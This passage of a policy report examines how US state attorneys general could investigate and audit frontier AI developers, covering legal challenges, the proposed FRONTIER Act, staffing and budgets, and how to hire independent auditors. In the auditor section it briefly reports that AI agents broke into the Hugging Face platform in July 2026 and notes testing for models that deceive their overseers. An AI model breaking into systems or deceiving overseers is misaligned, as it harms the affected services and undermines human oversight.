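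A developer could also claim that the attorney general was punishing it for something it had said. Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors the press, made this claim against Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general. After the group reported that advertisements on X were appearing beside antisemitic posts, Paxton opened an investigation, called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" in a press release, and demanded records of its funding and reporting. In *Media Matters for America v. Paxton* (2025), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a preliminary injunction that stopped him from enforcing the demand.

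That ruling may help developers less than it seems. Paxton did not dispute that the investigation was retaliatory, so the judges did not have to weigh a serious defence of his motives. Courthouse News reports that one of the three judges agreed with the result but did not think the investigation's chilling effect was enough to show harm. When the same group sued Missouri's attorney general, that office contested the retaliation claim and also argued that the court had no jurisdiction and that the claim was not ripe. *First Choice* weakens only the ripeness argument.

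A demand for technical material can also be challenged as retaliation. In an order, the D.C. Circuit (2025) described a later FTC demand to Media Matters that included all the data sets and code needed to replicate the group's studies of advertising on social media. Media Matters sued to quash that demand as retaliation too. An attorney general investigating a developer that has publicly opposed AI regulation would be wise to record the reason for opening the inquiry before sending anything, and to keep opinions of the company out of the press release.

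### Trade secrets, public records and legal advice

Developers will claim that their test methods, safeguards and model weights are trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors lack it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Such claims rarely defeat an investigative demand and more often lead to conditions on who may see the material. California's Evidence Code lets an owner withhold a trade secret only if doing so would not tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a state government.

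The company has a stronger case if the state might publish what it receives. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to tell the state the ingredients of each brand, and allowed officials to publish them. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down the law because publication would have destroyed valuable property without compensation. An attorney general can answer this objection by promising confidentiality in writing, if the state's public-records law lets the office keep that promise.

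State law generally lets an attorney general withhold a developer's confidential material from public-records requests. Illinois and New York exempt trade secrets where disclosure would cause competitive harm, and California exempts the attorney general's investigative files. But these exemptions usually allow an office to withhold a record without requiring it to, and they do not stop a judge from ordering disclosure in a lawsuit. A careful developer will therefore want a written promise of confidentiality even where an exemption clearly applies.

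The protection should survive if the attorney general passes the material to a state-contracted auditor, provided the contract requires the firm to keep the material confidential and makes clear that the firm is the state's agent for this work. A trade secret remains secret when everyone who receives it has a duty to keep it confidential. Under California's public-records law, an agency that discloses an exempt record to a member of the public can lose the exemption, but the definition of "member of the public" excludes an agent acting for the agency.

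Audit records remain subject to public-records law when the state hires a private firm. In Illinois, a record that a contractor holds while performing a government function can count as a public record, with the same exemptions. California makes it a crime for a state officer to reveal confidential business information obtained through an investigative subpoena. That rule was written with officers in mind, so the state's contract should bind the firm's staff to an equivalent duty.

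Attorney-client privilege, by contrast, can defeat a demand outright. It protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers made to obtain legal advice, but not the underlying facts. The company could withhold an email asking its lawyer whether fifteen exercises were enough, but it would still have to disclose that it ran fifteen.

A developer might try to extend the privilege to its safety tests by having its lawyers commission them. After Capital One suffered a data breach in 2019, its outside lawyers hired a security firm to investigate, and the bank argued that the firm's report was legal work product. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one even without any prospect of a lawsuit. Tests that a safety framework requires look even more like ordinary business activity.

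Privileged documents are the only ones a developer has good reason to keep from any auditor, including one working for the state. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave lawyers' bills and meeting minutes to a federal audit agency that was checking its defence contracts. The tax authorities then asked for the same papers, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the university had given up its privilege by showing them to the auditors. Most federal appeals courts take this view, even where the agency promised confidentiality. A company loses the privilege when it volunteers a document to the state, whether a state employee or a contractor reads it. An attorney general can reduce these disputes by saying at the start that the auditors do not need to see the developer's legal advice.

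### Records and offices in another state

A developer cannot avoid a valid demand by keeping its logs on a server in another state. The Texas statute, like many others, covers documents in a company's "possession, custody, or control", wherever they are. The state must also have jurisdiction over the company, which is harder to establish. California has jurisdiction over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because they have their headquarters there. New York and Illinois would have to base jurisdiction on the business a developer does in the state.

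This should be enough for a model that the developer sells to residents. In *Ford Motor v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the Supreme Court let state courts hear claims about cars that Ford had first sold elsewhere, because Ford marketed the same models in those states. A model that only the developer's staff in San Francisco use is a harder case. The developer would argue that nothing relevant happened in Illinois. The state could reply that the developer has customers there and published a framework that covers internal models, and that people in Illinois may rely on that framework.

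Outsiders who hold evidence are harder to compel. A testing contractor in Oregon that does no business in New York could probably ignore a demand from New York's attorney general, who would need help from an Oregon court or official. A New York judge also cannot authorise investigators to enter an office in California, so New York would need the company's consent, California's cooperation, or access to the model over the internet.

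An attorney general who sends a demand across state lines may also be sued where the recipient is located. In the Media Matters case, the D.C. Circuit held that Paxton could be sued in Washington because he had aimed the demand at a group there and sent a process server to deliver it. According to Regulatory Oversight, a legal blog, the decision reflects a growing willingness among federal courts to take jurisdiction over state attorneys general. A developer in San Francisco would cite it if it sued New York's attorney general in federal court in California.

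### Federal preemption

All of this assumes that the state's law is still in force. Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law, and a developer that could establish preemption might not need its other arguments.

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 told the US Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered onerous. It also threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding and called for legislation to create a single national standard. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so a developer could not refuse a subpoena by citing the order. The task force would have to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution. The order suggests arguing, among other things, that state AI laws regulate interstate commerce.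 The Supreme Court made that argument harder in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld a California rule on pork that mostly affected farms in other states.

Congress can displace these laws. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would do so. It would require each large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside firm every year to audit its compliance. The audit clause closely resembles the Illinois one. The bill defines a large developer mainly by its spending, which must be at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and also requires revenue above $50 million. It would therefore cover a well-funded laboratory with few customers, which the state laws might not.

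The largest developers, with $10 billion in AI spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organization. This private body, licensed by the Commerce Department, would judge whether the developer's frameworks and safeguards are adequate and report at least every six months. None of the three state laws requires such a check.

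State attorneys general could opt in to the federal scheme. The table compares what they would receive with what the Commerce Department's new Under Secretary for AI Security would receive.

| | Under Secretary | State attorney general who opts in |
|---|---|---|
| **Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk** | Full reports | The same reports |
| **Annual compliance audit** | Redacted report, plus an unredacted copy | Redacted report |
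| **Six-monthly adequacy assessment** | Full report and, on request, supporting materials | Redacted report; may ask the Under Secretary to review redactions |

The drafting leaves some doubt about the last row. One clause lets attorneys general opt in to receive the assessment reports, which the verification organizations submit in full. But another gives them a redacted copy, and the clause on unredacted access mentions only the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General. The last two clauses suggest that the states would get the redacted version.

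An attorney general who opted in could sue for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting separately. The office would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first. If the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, the state could not start one, and a court would pause any case the state had already begun. The bill gives state attorneys general no power to demand test records or order an audit. The office would have to use its existing powers under state law to get those records or anything redacted from the reports.

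#### What would be left of state law

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the bill targets. A state might argue that the word "new" exempts existing laws, but the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them suggests that the bill covers existing laws too.

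The auditing clause covers any requirement that a developer give someone else access to a model, its weights or its evaluation results for an audit related to catastrophic risk. A state law giving the attorney general power to run audits would almost certainly fall within it. But the bill preserves generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, which should include ordinary consumer-protection statutes and the investigative powers attached to them. If so, an attorney general could still demand the test logs when investigating whether the company had misled its customers, though the developer would argue that the demand was in effect a state audit.

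The Supreme Court faced a similar dispute in *Cuomo v. Clearing House Association* (2009). Federal law reserves the inspection of national banks to federal authorities, and New York's attorney general wanted lending records from several national banks. The Court held that he could sue the banks to enforce state law and obtain evidence in the lawsuit, but could not issue his own subpoenas beforehand. The FRONTIER Act uses different words, so the result might differ. Losing the power to issue subpoenas before suing would matter a great deal to an office that needs records to decide whether to sue.

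The bill sets no delay for the preemption clause, but developers would have at least a year after enactment before they had to publish a federal framework or commission an audit. California's framework duty could therefore end a year before the federal one began.

#### The case for one rule and the case against

Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country and should not have to satisfy fifty regulators. The three existing state laws are so similar that complying with all of them probably costs little more than complying with one, but this could change if New York adopts its own verification scheme and other states adopt theirs. A federal office could also draw on classified information that no state has about weapons and cyberattacks.

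Attorneys general of both parties have opposed preemption. Forty of them wrote to Congress in May 2025 against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, and 36 wrote again that November. The Senate had by then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The attorneys general argued that states see new harms first and that preemption would leave the public unprotected because Congress had not passed protections.

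That argument was strong against a moratorium but is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which would replace the state duties with federal ones, some of them stricter. Developers would have to report the theft of model weights even if nobody had been hurt, and attorneys general in the 47 states without a frontier law would gain a right to sue. But states would lose the ability to go further. No legislature could give its attorney general the full audit report or let the office choose the auditor, even if the federal audits turned out to be poor. Enforcement would also depend more on the US Attorney General, who could take over a case and settle it cheaply.

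The FRONTIER Act had not become law by early October 2026. The Congress in which Obernolte introduced it continues after the November elections, but only until 3 January 2027. Unless both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it before then, it lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

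## Staff, money and expertise in attorney-general offices

Even if a court upholds the attorney general's order and the hypothetical company hands over its hacking-test logs, interpreting the logs requires specialists, and attorneys general have not usually employed them.

### What the offices have now

New York has made the most visible start on building a staff, but it has divided the work between two offices that answer to different elected officials.

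On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of RAISE. The unit is part of the office's Economic Justice Division and will work closely with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in that division, to lead it. The office is starting by recruiting attorneys, which is slightly odd for a unit that must also lend technical expertise to investigators across the office, though it may hire technologists later.

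Besides RAISE, the unit will enforce laws on companion chatbots, computer-generated performers in advertisements, intimate images and data security, according to The Legal 500. These laws apply to far more companies than RAISE does. People harmed by a chatbot or a leaked photograph will complain to the attorney general, but hardly anyone outside an AI company would notice if it skipped a hacking test. Unless the office reserves some staff for frontier developers, complaints about other matters will probably take up most of the unit's first year.

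The other office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), answers to Governor Kathy Hochul. It is the part of the Department of Financial Services that administers RAISE, and it will publish an annual report on the safety of frontier models. Its first full-time hire is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at Theta Lake, an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, which relays the governor's September announcement, reports that department staff with expertise in cybersecurity, AI and technology regulation were already working on the law, and that more full-time staff would join in the following weeks and months.

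New York has budgeted $10.4 million to implement RAISE, according to the Ukrainian financial news site Finance.ua (*Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*). The money is for IT systems and a team to monitor compliance, and the administration had not said how large the office would eventually be. The figure is second-hand, and it is unclear how much will pay for staff or whether any will go to the attorney general. Large developers must also pay assessments towards the state's oversight, so taxpayers may not bear the whole cost.

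DIGIT also has other work. When Hochul proposed it in January 2026, she described a "central, authoritative body for digital safety and technological governance", and National Law Review's *New York Governor Unveils New AI Agenda* (2026) connects its role with laws on social media, algorithmic pricing and chatbots. But the Department of Financial Services already sends examiners into banks and insurers. These examiners know how to check whether a company follows its own written procedures, so ASSET could usefully borrow a few of them.

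The size of the attorney general's office in California and Illinois is a poor guide to its capacity for audits. California's attorney general leads a department of several thousand people and Illinois's leads an office of several hundred, but most of them work on criminal cases, defend state agencies or do other work unrelated to AI. Neither state seems to have an equivalent of ASSET. Some attorneys general, including Oregon's, have hired technologists, who can read code and spot a suspicious log, but an audit team needs more than one or two of them.

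### How much of an audit the state should do itself

An office this short of specialists has to decide which parts of an audit to do itself. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing audit regimes, which cover aviation, medical software, credit ratings, company accounts, radio devices, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online-platform regime is European and the rest are American. For each regime, the paper records whether public or private bodies develop the audit, collect the evidence and judge it.

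They then rated each regime's "criticality", which combines the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of verifying compliance and the sensitivity of the information. They could not measure these directly, so they used stand-ins. The UK government's register of national risks stood in for harm to outsiders, and the length of the relevant technical standards and the share still being drafted stood in for uncertainty.

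Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in highly critical industries dominated by a few firms. In aviation, they are heavily involved at every step. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

Applying this to AI, the paper recommends that public bodies take a direct part in the most sensitive model tests, those that need access to a model's internal workings or might reveal how to misuse it for a cyberattack or a weapon. Under public oversight, private firms could audit a company's governance and most of its security, and run standard benchmarks. In the hacking example, a private firm could establish that staff ran only fifteen exercises, while public testers would help find out what the model can do without its safeguards.

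The study shows who audits in these industries but not whether the audits work, a limit it acknowledges. Its advice also depends heavily on how dangerous AI is. The study averages all its industry and audit factors on a scale from 1 to 3, and puts AI anywhere between 1.7 and 2.86. The bottom of that range is close to credit ratings, at 1.5, and the top is above nuclear cybersecurity, at 2.66. Someone who doubts that AI poses catastrophic risks could use the same method to justify leaving nearly everything to private auditors.

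Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments alone can keep up, so they want private auditors to do most of the auditing, including the sensitive parts. They propose that policymakers set up an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the non-profit that Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. The government would approve the new body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

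Overseeing private auditors would still require many public-interest staff. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has employed several hundred people. Stein and colleagues put the public staff needed for accounting audits at under 30, but they counted only two positions at the Securities and Exchange Commission that deal with the board, and left out the board's own staff. Their comparison therefore understates the staff needed to oversee private auditors.

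The two proposals are easier for an attorney general to reconcile than they look. Robert Trager co-wrote both papers, although the 2026 paper states that most of its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. Stein and colleagues consider both a public body's own staff and auditors it appoints suitable for critical tests, and a firm hired by the state would qualify. The office could therefore hire a private firm for specialised testing and still decide what to test and what the results mean. But it would need at least a few employees who understand the work well enough to make those decisions.

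### Skills to hire, borrow or buy

Stein and colleagues suggest different staff for different parts of an audit: compliance auditors for governance, security professionals for security, and machine-learning engineers for benchmarks. Adversarial tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful, need both machine-learning engineers and specialists in the harm being tested. An attorney general also needs lawyers. The last column of the table lists ways a small office might find each skill.

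| Skill | Use in an audit | How an office could get it |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Deciding whether a missed test breaks the framework | Already has it |
| **Internal-controls auditing** | Tracing a release decision through the records to see whether staff followed procedure | Hire, or borrow from a state auditor or financial regulator |
| **Security** | Checking the protection of model weights and whether anyone altered the logs | Hire one or two people; buy large simulated break-ins |
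| **Machine-learning evaluation** | Rerunning tests and judging whether the originals were hard enough | Hire one or two people to supervise; buy most of the testing |
| **Biology, chemistry and advanced hacking** | Judging whether a model's output would really help an attacker | Borrow from universities or federal laboratories, or buy |

Few offices would have enough work to keep a virologist busy all year. But an office needs its own engineer who can evaluate machine-learning models, even when a contractor does the testing. Without one, the office could not write a sensible specification for the contractor, and might not notice if the contractor gave the model too little time or the wrong tools.

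Attorney-general offices will find it difficult to recruit deep-learning engineers. Stein and colleagues collected average salaries in 2024 as a rough measure of how specialised each kind of auditor is. A deep-learning engineer earned $150,000 or $182,000, depending on the salary website, compared with $122,000 for a nuclear cybersecurity analyst and $85,000 to $95,000 for a financial accountant. These are market-wide averages, and the leading laboratories pay much more. Anthropic and OpenAI have advertised engineering jobs with base salaries above $300,000, excluding shares, which is more than the $250,000 New York pays its governor.

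Attorneys general have long recruited lawyers who could earn far more at private firms, partly by offering interesting cases and early responsibility. The UK AI Security Institute has attracted senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some AI specialists will also accept lower pay for public work. But the institute can offer them a large group of technical colleagues and early access to new models. A state office with one engineer would have a harder time keeping that person.

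### A budget for auditing five developers

Stein and colleagues estimated that a public body auditing advanced AI across a jurisdiction as large as the United States would need hundreds of staff. They divided the number of federal audit staff in other industries by each industry's revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. This gave 600 to 900 staff based on aviation, which has about 1,800 federal audit staff, and 100 to 200 based on medical devices, which have about 1,200.

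The largest estimate, of 1,250 to 2,000 staff, comes from nuclear cybersecurity, where the paper counts only 36 people. It is so high because the paper divides by its estimate of what American nuclear plants spend on cybersecurity, about $0.36 billion, rather than by the plants' revenue. The arithmetic also looks wrong, since 36 people for $0.36 billion is 100 per billion and the paper gives 67. The paper describes all these figures as rough approximations and acknowledges that the size of the industry may not track the demand for audits. AI revenue has grown quickly since 2024, but an attorney general's workload depends more on the number of developers and models.

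Counting the work directly is more useful for a state office. Suppose the office audits five large developers once a year, and each audit takes eight people twelve weeks. That is 5 × 8 × 12 = 480 person-weeks. If a full-time employee works 46 weeks a year after holidays and sickness, the office needs 480 ÷ 46, or slightly more than ten people.

The total is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Assumption | Person-weeks a year | Full-time staff |
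|---|---|---|
| **Starting case** | 480 | 10.4 |
| **Four people for six weeks, checking records only** | 120 | 2.6 |
| **Ten developers instead of five** | 960 | 20.9 |
| **Staff spend 30% of their time on training and other cases** | 480 | 14.9 |
| **Adding a small adversarial test for each developer (ten people, four weeks)** | 680 | 14.8 |
| **Adding a very large one instead (100 people, four weeks)** | 2,480 | 53.9 |

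The starting case also leaves out scheduling. Ten people cannot form two teams of eight, and a single team doing five audits in sequence would need 60 weeks. The office would have to overlap the audits, with each specialist moving to the next developer as soon as they finished their part, or hire enough people for a second team. Either approach might still fall short if several developers released models in the same month.

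The starting case allows eight people for twelve weeks, or 96 person-weeks, per developer. Whether that is realistic depends on the audit tasks, but it would cover both a governance audit and a cybersecurity audit, based on a survey by Stein and colleagues. In early 2024 they asked specialists how many people each audit task would need, both then and in one to three years if the risks proved serious. Eleven people at AI laboratories, regulators, universities and non-profits replied. Adding up the later estimates for the separate tasks, and counting a month as four weeks, gives roughly 5 to 38 person-weeks for a governance audit and 14 to 36 for a cybersecurity audit.

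It would not cover much adversarial testing. The same specialists estimated that experts probing one model for dangerous abilities would need 10 to 100 people for a month, or 40 to 400 person-weeks. Only eleven people replied, and they stressed that their estimates were uncertain, but even the low end would use nearly half the time allotted to a developer, which may release or substantially update several models in a year. An office of ten could therefore check whether companies kept their promises, but would have to buy or borrow most of the capacity to test what the companies' models can do.

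The cost of the starting case depends on prices that vary by state. The ones below are assumptions for illustration.

| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay** | Eleven staff at an average of $150,000, plus 40% for benefits | $2.31 million |
| **Travel** | Eight people on site for four weeks per audit, at $3,000 a week each | $0.48 million |
| **Computing** | $100,000 per developer for running tests and storing results | $0.50 million |
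| **Security** | A secure room, separate machines and background checks | $0.60 million |
| **Total** | | $3.89 million |

If five of the eleven were engineers earning $300,000, the total would rise to about $4.9 million. Security is probably the worst item to cut, even though an office would be most tempted to cut it. A leak of model weights or details of a developer's safeguards from a state office could cause the kind of harm the frontier laws are meant to prevent.

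Four million dollars is more than a third of New York's reported budget for implementing RAISE, so an attorney general could not easily absorb it. Divided equally among the five developers, the cost would be about $780,000 each, less than 0.2% of revenue even for a company just above the $500 million threshold. A legislature could recover it from them through a fee like the one in Illinois. Recruitment looks like the harder problem, because approving ten positions does not ensure that ten qualified people will apply.

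### Sharing staff between states

California, New York and Illinois have such similar laws that building three separate teams to examine the same five companies would be wasteful. If they shared the 480 person-weeks equally, each would supply about three and a half people. California might contribute security specialists, for example, and New York might contribute people with experience of examining banks.

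In November 2026, 42 attorneys general jointly reached a $183.5 million settlement with Acima, a lease-to-own finance company, over misleading advertising, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). A few offices typically do most of the work in such cases. The states received $1.5 million of the settlement, and most of the rest went to consumers as restitution and lower lease balances. The states' share averaged about $36,000 each, so a series of such settlements would not pay for a permanent technical staff.

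A joint AI audit would also be harder to organise than a joint advertising case. Only three states have frontier laws, so an attorney general from a fourth could lend staff but would have to base any demands on consumer-protection law. The participating offices would need a written agreement on who may hold the developer's records, because public-records laws differ by state and a developer would worry about the one that protects its records least. Elections could also cause offices to leave the group or join it. Thirteen new attorneys general are due to take office in January 2027, and The Legal 500 notes that some of them campaigned on issues including AI safety.

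The Consortium of Privacy Regulators is a possible model for a more permanent arrangement. The California Privacy Protection Agency and several attorneys general, including those of California and Oregon, formed it in 2025 to share expertise and coordinate investigations under their states' privacy laws. Neither New York nor Illinois was a founding member. Members already exchange technical knowledge about software companies, but a privacy investigator who understands how a website tracks its visitors would need a lot of training to assess a test of whether an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon.

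The attorney-general AI task force, which Jeff Jackson of North Carolina announced with his Utah counterpart, is less suitable for this work because its partners include OpenAI and Microsoft. Their involvement makes sense for a group that wants to learn about the technology and discuss voluntary safeguards, and attorneys general could use the task force to train their staff. But it should not plan audits or recommend auditors, because a company that might be audited would take part in the discussion.

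Federal testers have the most relevant experience, both at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and at federal laboratories that employ weapons specialists. But the Trump administration's opposition to state AI laws is an obstacle to getting their help. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". An attorney general could ask for technical advice or federal test results, but would be unwise to plan an audit that depended on either.

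Universities are easier to approach. They have machine-learning researchers, biologists and security specialists, often on the same campus, and a state can usually contract with its own public universities faster than with a private firm. But academics expect to publish, and some receive research funding or free computing from the developers they would be examining. Their teaching schedules also make it hard to spend twelve weeks at a developer's offices.

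Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies keep a pool of accredited experts from universities and private firms, with framework agreements to speed up their appointment. In these agreements, the state would settle rates, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest rules in advance. If an employee reported that a developer was about to release a model without the promised tests, the attorney general could have a specialist at work within days, whereas ordinary procurement might take months.

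## Hiring private auditors

An attorney general's office of ten people would have to hire outside firms for most of its adversarial testing. Few firms have the right skills, and nearly all depend on AI developers for income, free use of models or future recruits. The state can decide who assigns, pays for and checks the work, but it cannot remove the firms' ties to developers.

### Who could do the work

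Specialist evaluators know the most about frontier models. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have turned to a handful of small groups such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and that most such evaluators are non-profits. METR is best known for measuring how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo for testing whether models deceive their overseers. Such groups could judge whether the hypothetical company's twenty hacking exercises were hard enough, but they have less practice tracing a release decision through a company's records.

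METR has said that it does not take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models, but it accepts free use of the models. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR's investigation used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The investigators used a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A state investigating such an incident without the developer's help would have to pay for the computing itself, and $400,000 is four times the $100,000 per developer in the illustrative budget for a ten-person office.

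Evaluators also need developers to keep cooperating. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Informal contacts can also end suddenly. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, had earlier worked at Apollo Research, which suggests how small the field is. An evaluator working for an attorney general would depend less on the developer's goodwill for that job, because the office can compel records, but would probably still want the developer's cooperation on the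 next one.

Large accounting firms have far more people, and their staff know how to sample records, document evidence and follow independence rules. They have less expertise in the models. They are also customers and business partners of the developers. PwC became the first reseller of OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to more than 470,000 staff. Ernst & Young audits the accounts of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

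Security firms can test whether an outsider could steal model weights and whether anyone has altered a log. Some also have close ties to developers. Google owns Mandiant, one of the best-known investigators of cyberattacks, so a state could hardly hire Mandiant to examine Google or perhaps any of Google's competitors.

Individual auditors can also have financial ties to AI companies. Koivula and Tlaie point out in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025) that evaluators recruit from AI companies, and that former employees may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. These employees could lose money by finding a serious problem. Koivula and Tlaie also cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud.

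The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, argued against mandatory audits in 2025, saying that AI auditing lacked standards, rules of professional conduct and resources, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). Much of that was true, but Illinois will create demand for auditors from 2028, when every large developer must hire a firm each year. This should attract new firms, though it also creates a new conflict of interest for an attorney general to avoid, because a firm that sells a developer its Illinois audit cannot credibly check the same developer for the state.

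### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how to organise a market like this comes from industrial plants in western India. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state of Gujarat required many plants to submit an environmental audit every year, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Over two years, the economists and the state's pollution regulator compared 240 plants that stayed under this system with 233 plants, chosen at random, for which they changed the rules:

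1. Each plant received an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
3. Independent engineers went back and repeated about a fifth of the auditors' pollution readings.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

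The plants' emissions also fell by a modest amount, about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. Because the rules changed together, the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment more widely.

### Applying it to five developers

Paying auditors from a central fund works with any number of clients, but random assignment is harder to use in a small market. Suppose six firms are qualified to examine the hypothetical company. One already does the company's Illinois audit, another resells its products, a third employs two of its former safety staff, and a fourth relies on its free credits. Excluding these firms for conflicts of interest would leave the state only two to choose between at random.

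If the company feared one of the two remaining firms, it could disqualify that firm by offering it a large contract. A plant in Gujarat could not easily have done this, because it did not know which auditor it would get and there were many more to choose from. To prevent this tactic, an attorney general could keep a panel of approved firms that agree to tell the office before accepting new work from any large developer. Some good firms would refuse to join, since the developers can offer them more work than the state can.

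For the same reason, paying the auditor centrally solves less of the problem than it did in Gujarat. An auditor paid by the state doesn't depend on the developer for that fee, but may still hope for testing contracts, free access or jobs from the developer later.

Repeat checks also need a different design. Rechecking a fifth of the audits means 47 repeat checks when there are 233 plants, but only one when there are five audits, which would leave four auditors unchecked. The office should therefore recheck part of every audit. If an audit contains forty findings, a second team could repeat eight of them, chosen at random after the first team has submitted its work. If five of the forty were wrong, the sample would have about a 69% chance of including at least one of them, and if only one was wrong, a 20% chance. The office should always recheck the few findings on which a lawsuit would depend,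 and use the random sample for the rest.

Another engineer can check a pollution reading by taking a second measurement. Some AI findings can be checked in a similar way, such as the number of exercises in a log or the date of a release. Findings about a model's performance are less stable, because results may change from one run to the next or with better tools. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that broadening a test from a single model to a system or several interacting agents adds many more sources of variation. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would be reasonable for facts in records. For judgements about a model, two competent teams could disagree in good faith, and a bonus might encourage the first to guess what the second would conclude.

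### Billing the company without letting it choose

States already send private examiners into companies at the companies' expense. Every state regulates insurers, and many legislatures have copied the Model Law on Examinations published by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents the state regulators. The model law lets a regulator hire accountants, actuaries and other specialists as examiners and bill the insurer, which has no say in who is hired.

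The model law forbids anyone with a conflict of interest or a financial stake in the insurer from examining it. But it lets the regulator hire independently practising professionals, such as actuaries, even if insurers sometimes hire them too. The drafters evidently expected a strict rule to leave some specialist jobs unfilled. An attorney general may need a similar exception for specialists such as the few people who can judge a test of whether an AI model can help with biological weapons. It would be safer to limit the exception to named individuals with a narrow task, and to have someone without the conflict sign the conclusion.

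The procedure for reports is also worth copying, because it lets the insurer correct mistakes but leaves the state to decide what the final report will be. The insurer sees the examiner's report and has up to 30 days to respond. The regulator then adopts the report, rejects it and sends the examiners back for more information, or calls a hearing.

This arrangement does little to control costs. Contract examiners commonly bill by the hour, and the insurer pays them instead of the state but cannot dismiss them. Insurers have long complained about this. An AI developer would make the same complaint, with some justification, if an attorney general sent it a team with no limit on its budget or time.

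In Britain, section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets financial regulators require a report on a bank or other financial firm from a "skilled person", usually an accountant, lawyer or consultant. The regulator can tell the firm to appoint a reviewer whom the regulator has nominated or approved. Since 2013, it has also been able to appoint the reviewer itself and recover the cost from the firm. Regulators use both methods, and the firm pays either way. The firm's other professional advisers have a legal duty to help the reviewer. A similar duty on an AI developer's testing contractors would be useful to an attorney general.

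A regulator should also decide at the start who can read the report. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority commissioned a section 166 review of how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers finished in 2016, and the authority published only a summary the following year. A parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018, after a long argument over whether to publish it.

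A reviewer approved by a regulator still has an interest in pleasing a company that may hire it again. In 2014, for example, New York's Department of Financial Services, which now administers the RAISE Act, found that PwC had weakened a report to regulators about a Japanese bank's payments because the bank asked it to. PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year suspension from some consulting work in the state. The department learned of the changes only through a later investigation. A firm that the bank could neither hire nor dismiss would have had much less reason to weaken the report.

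### Paying by results

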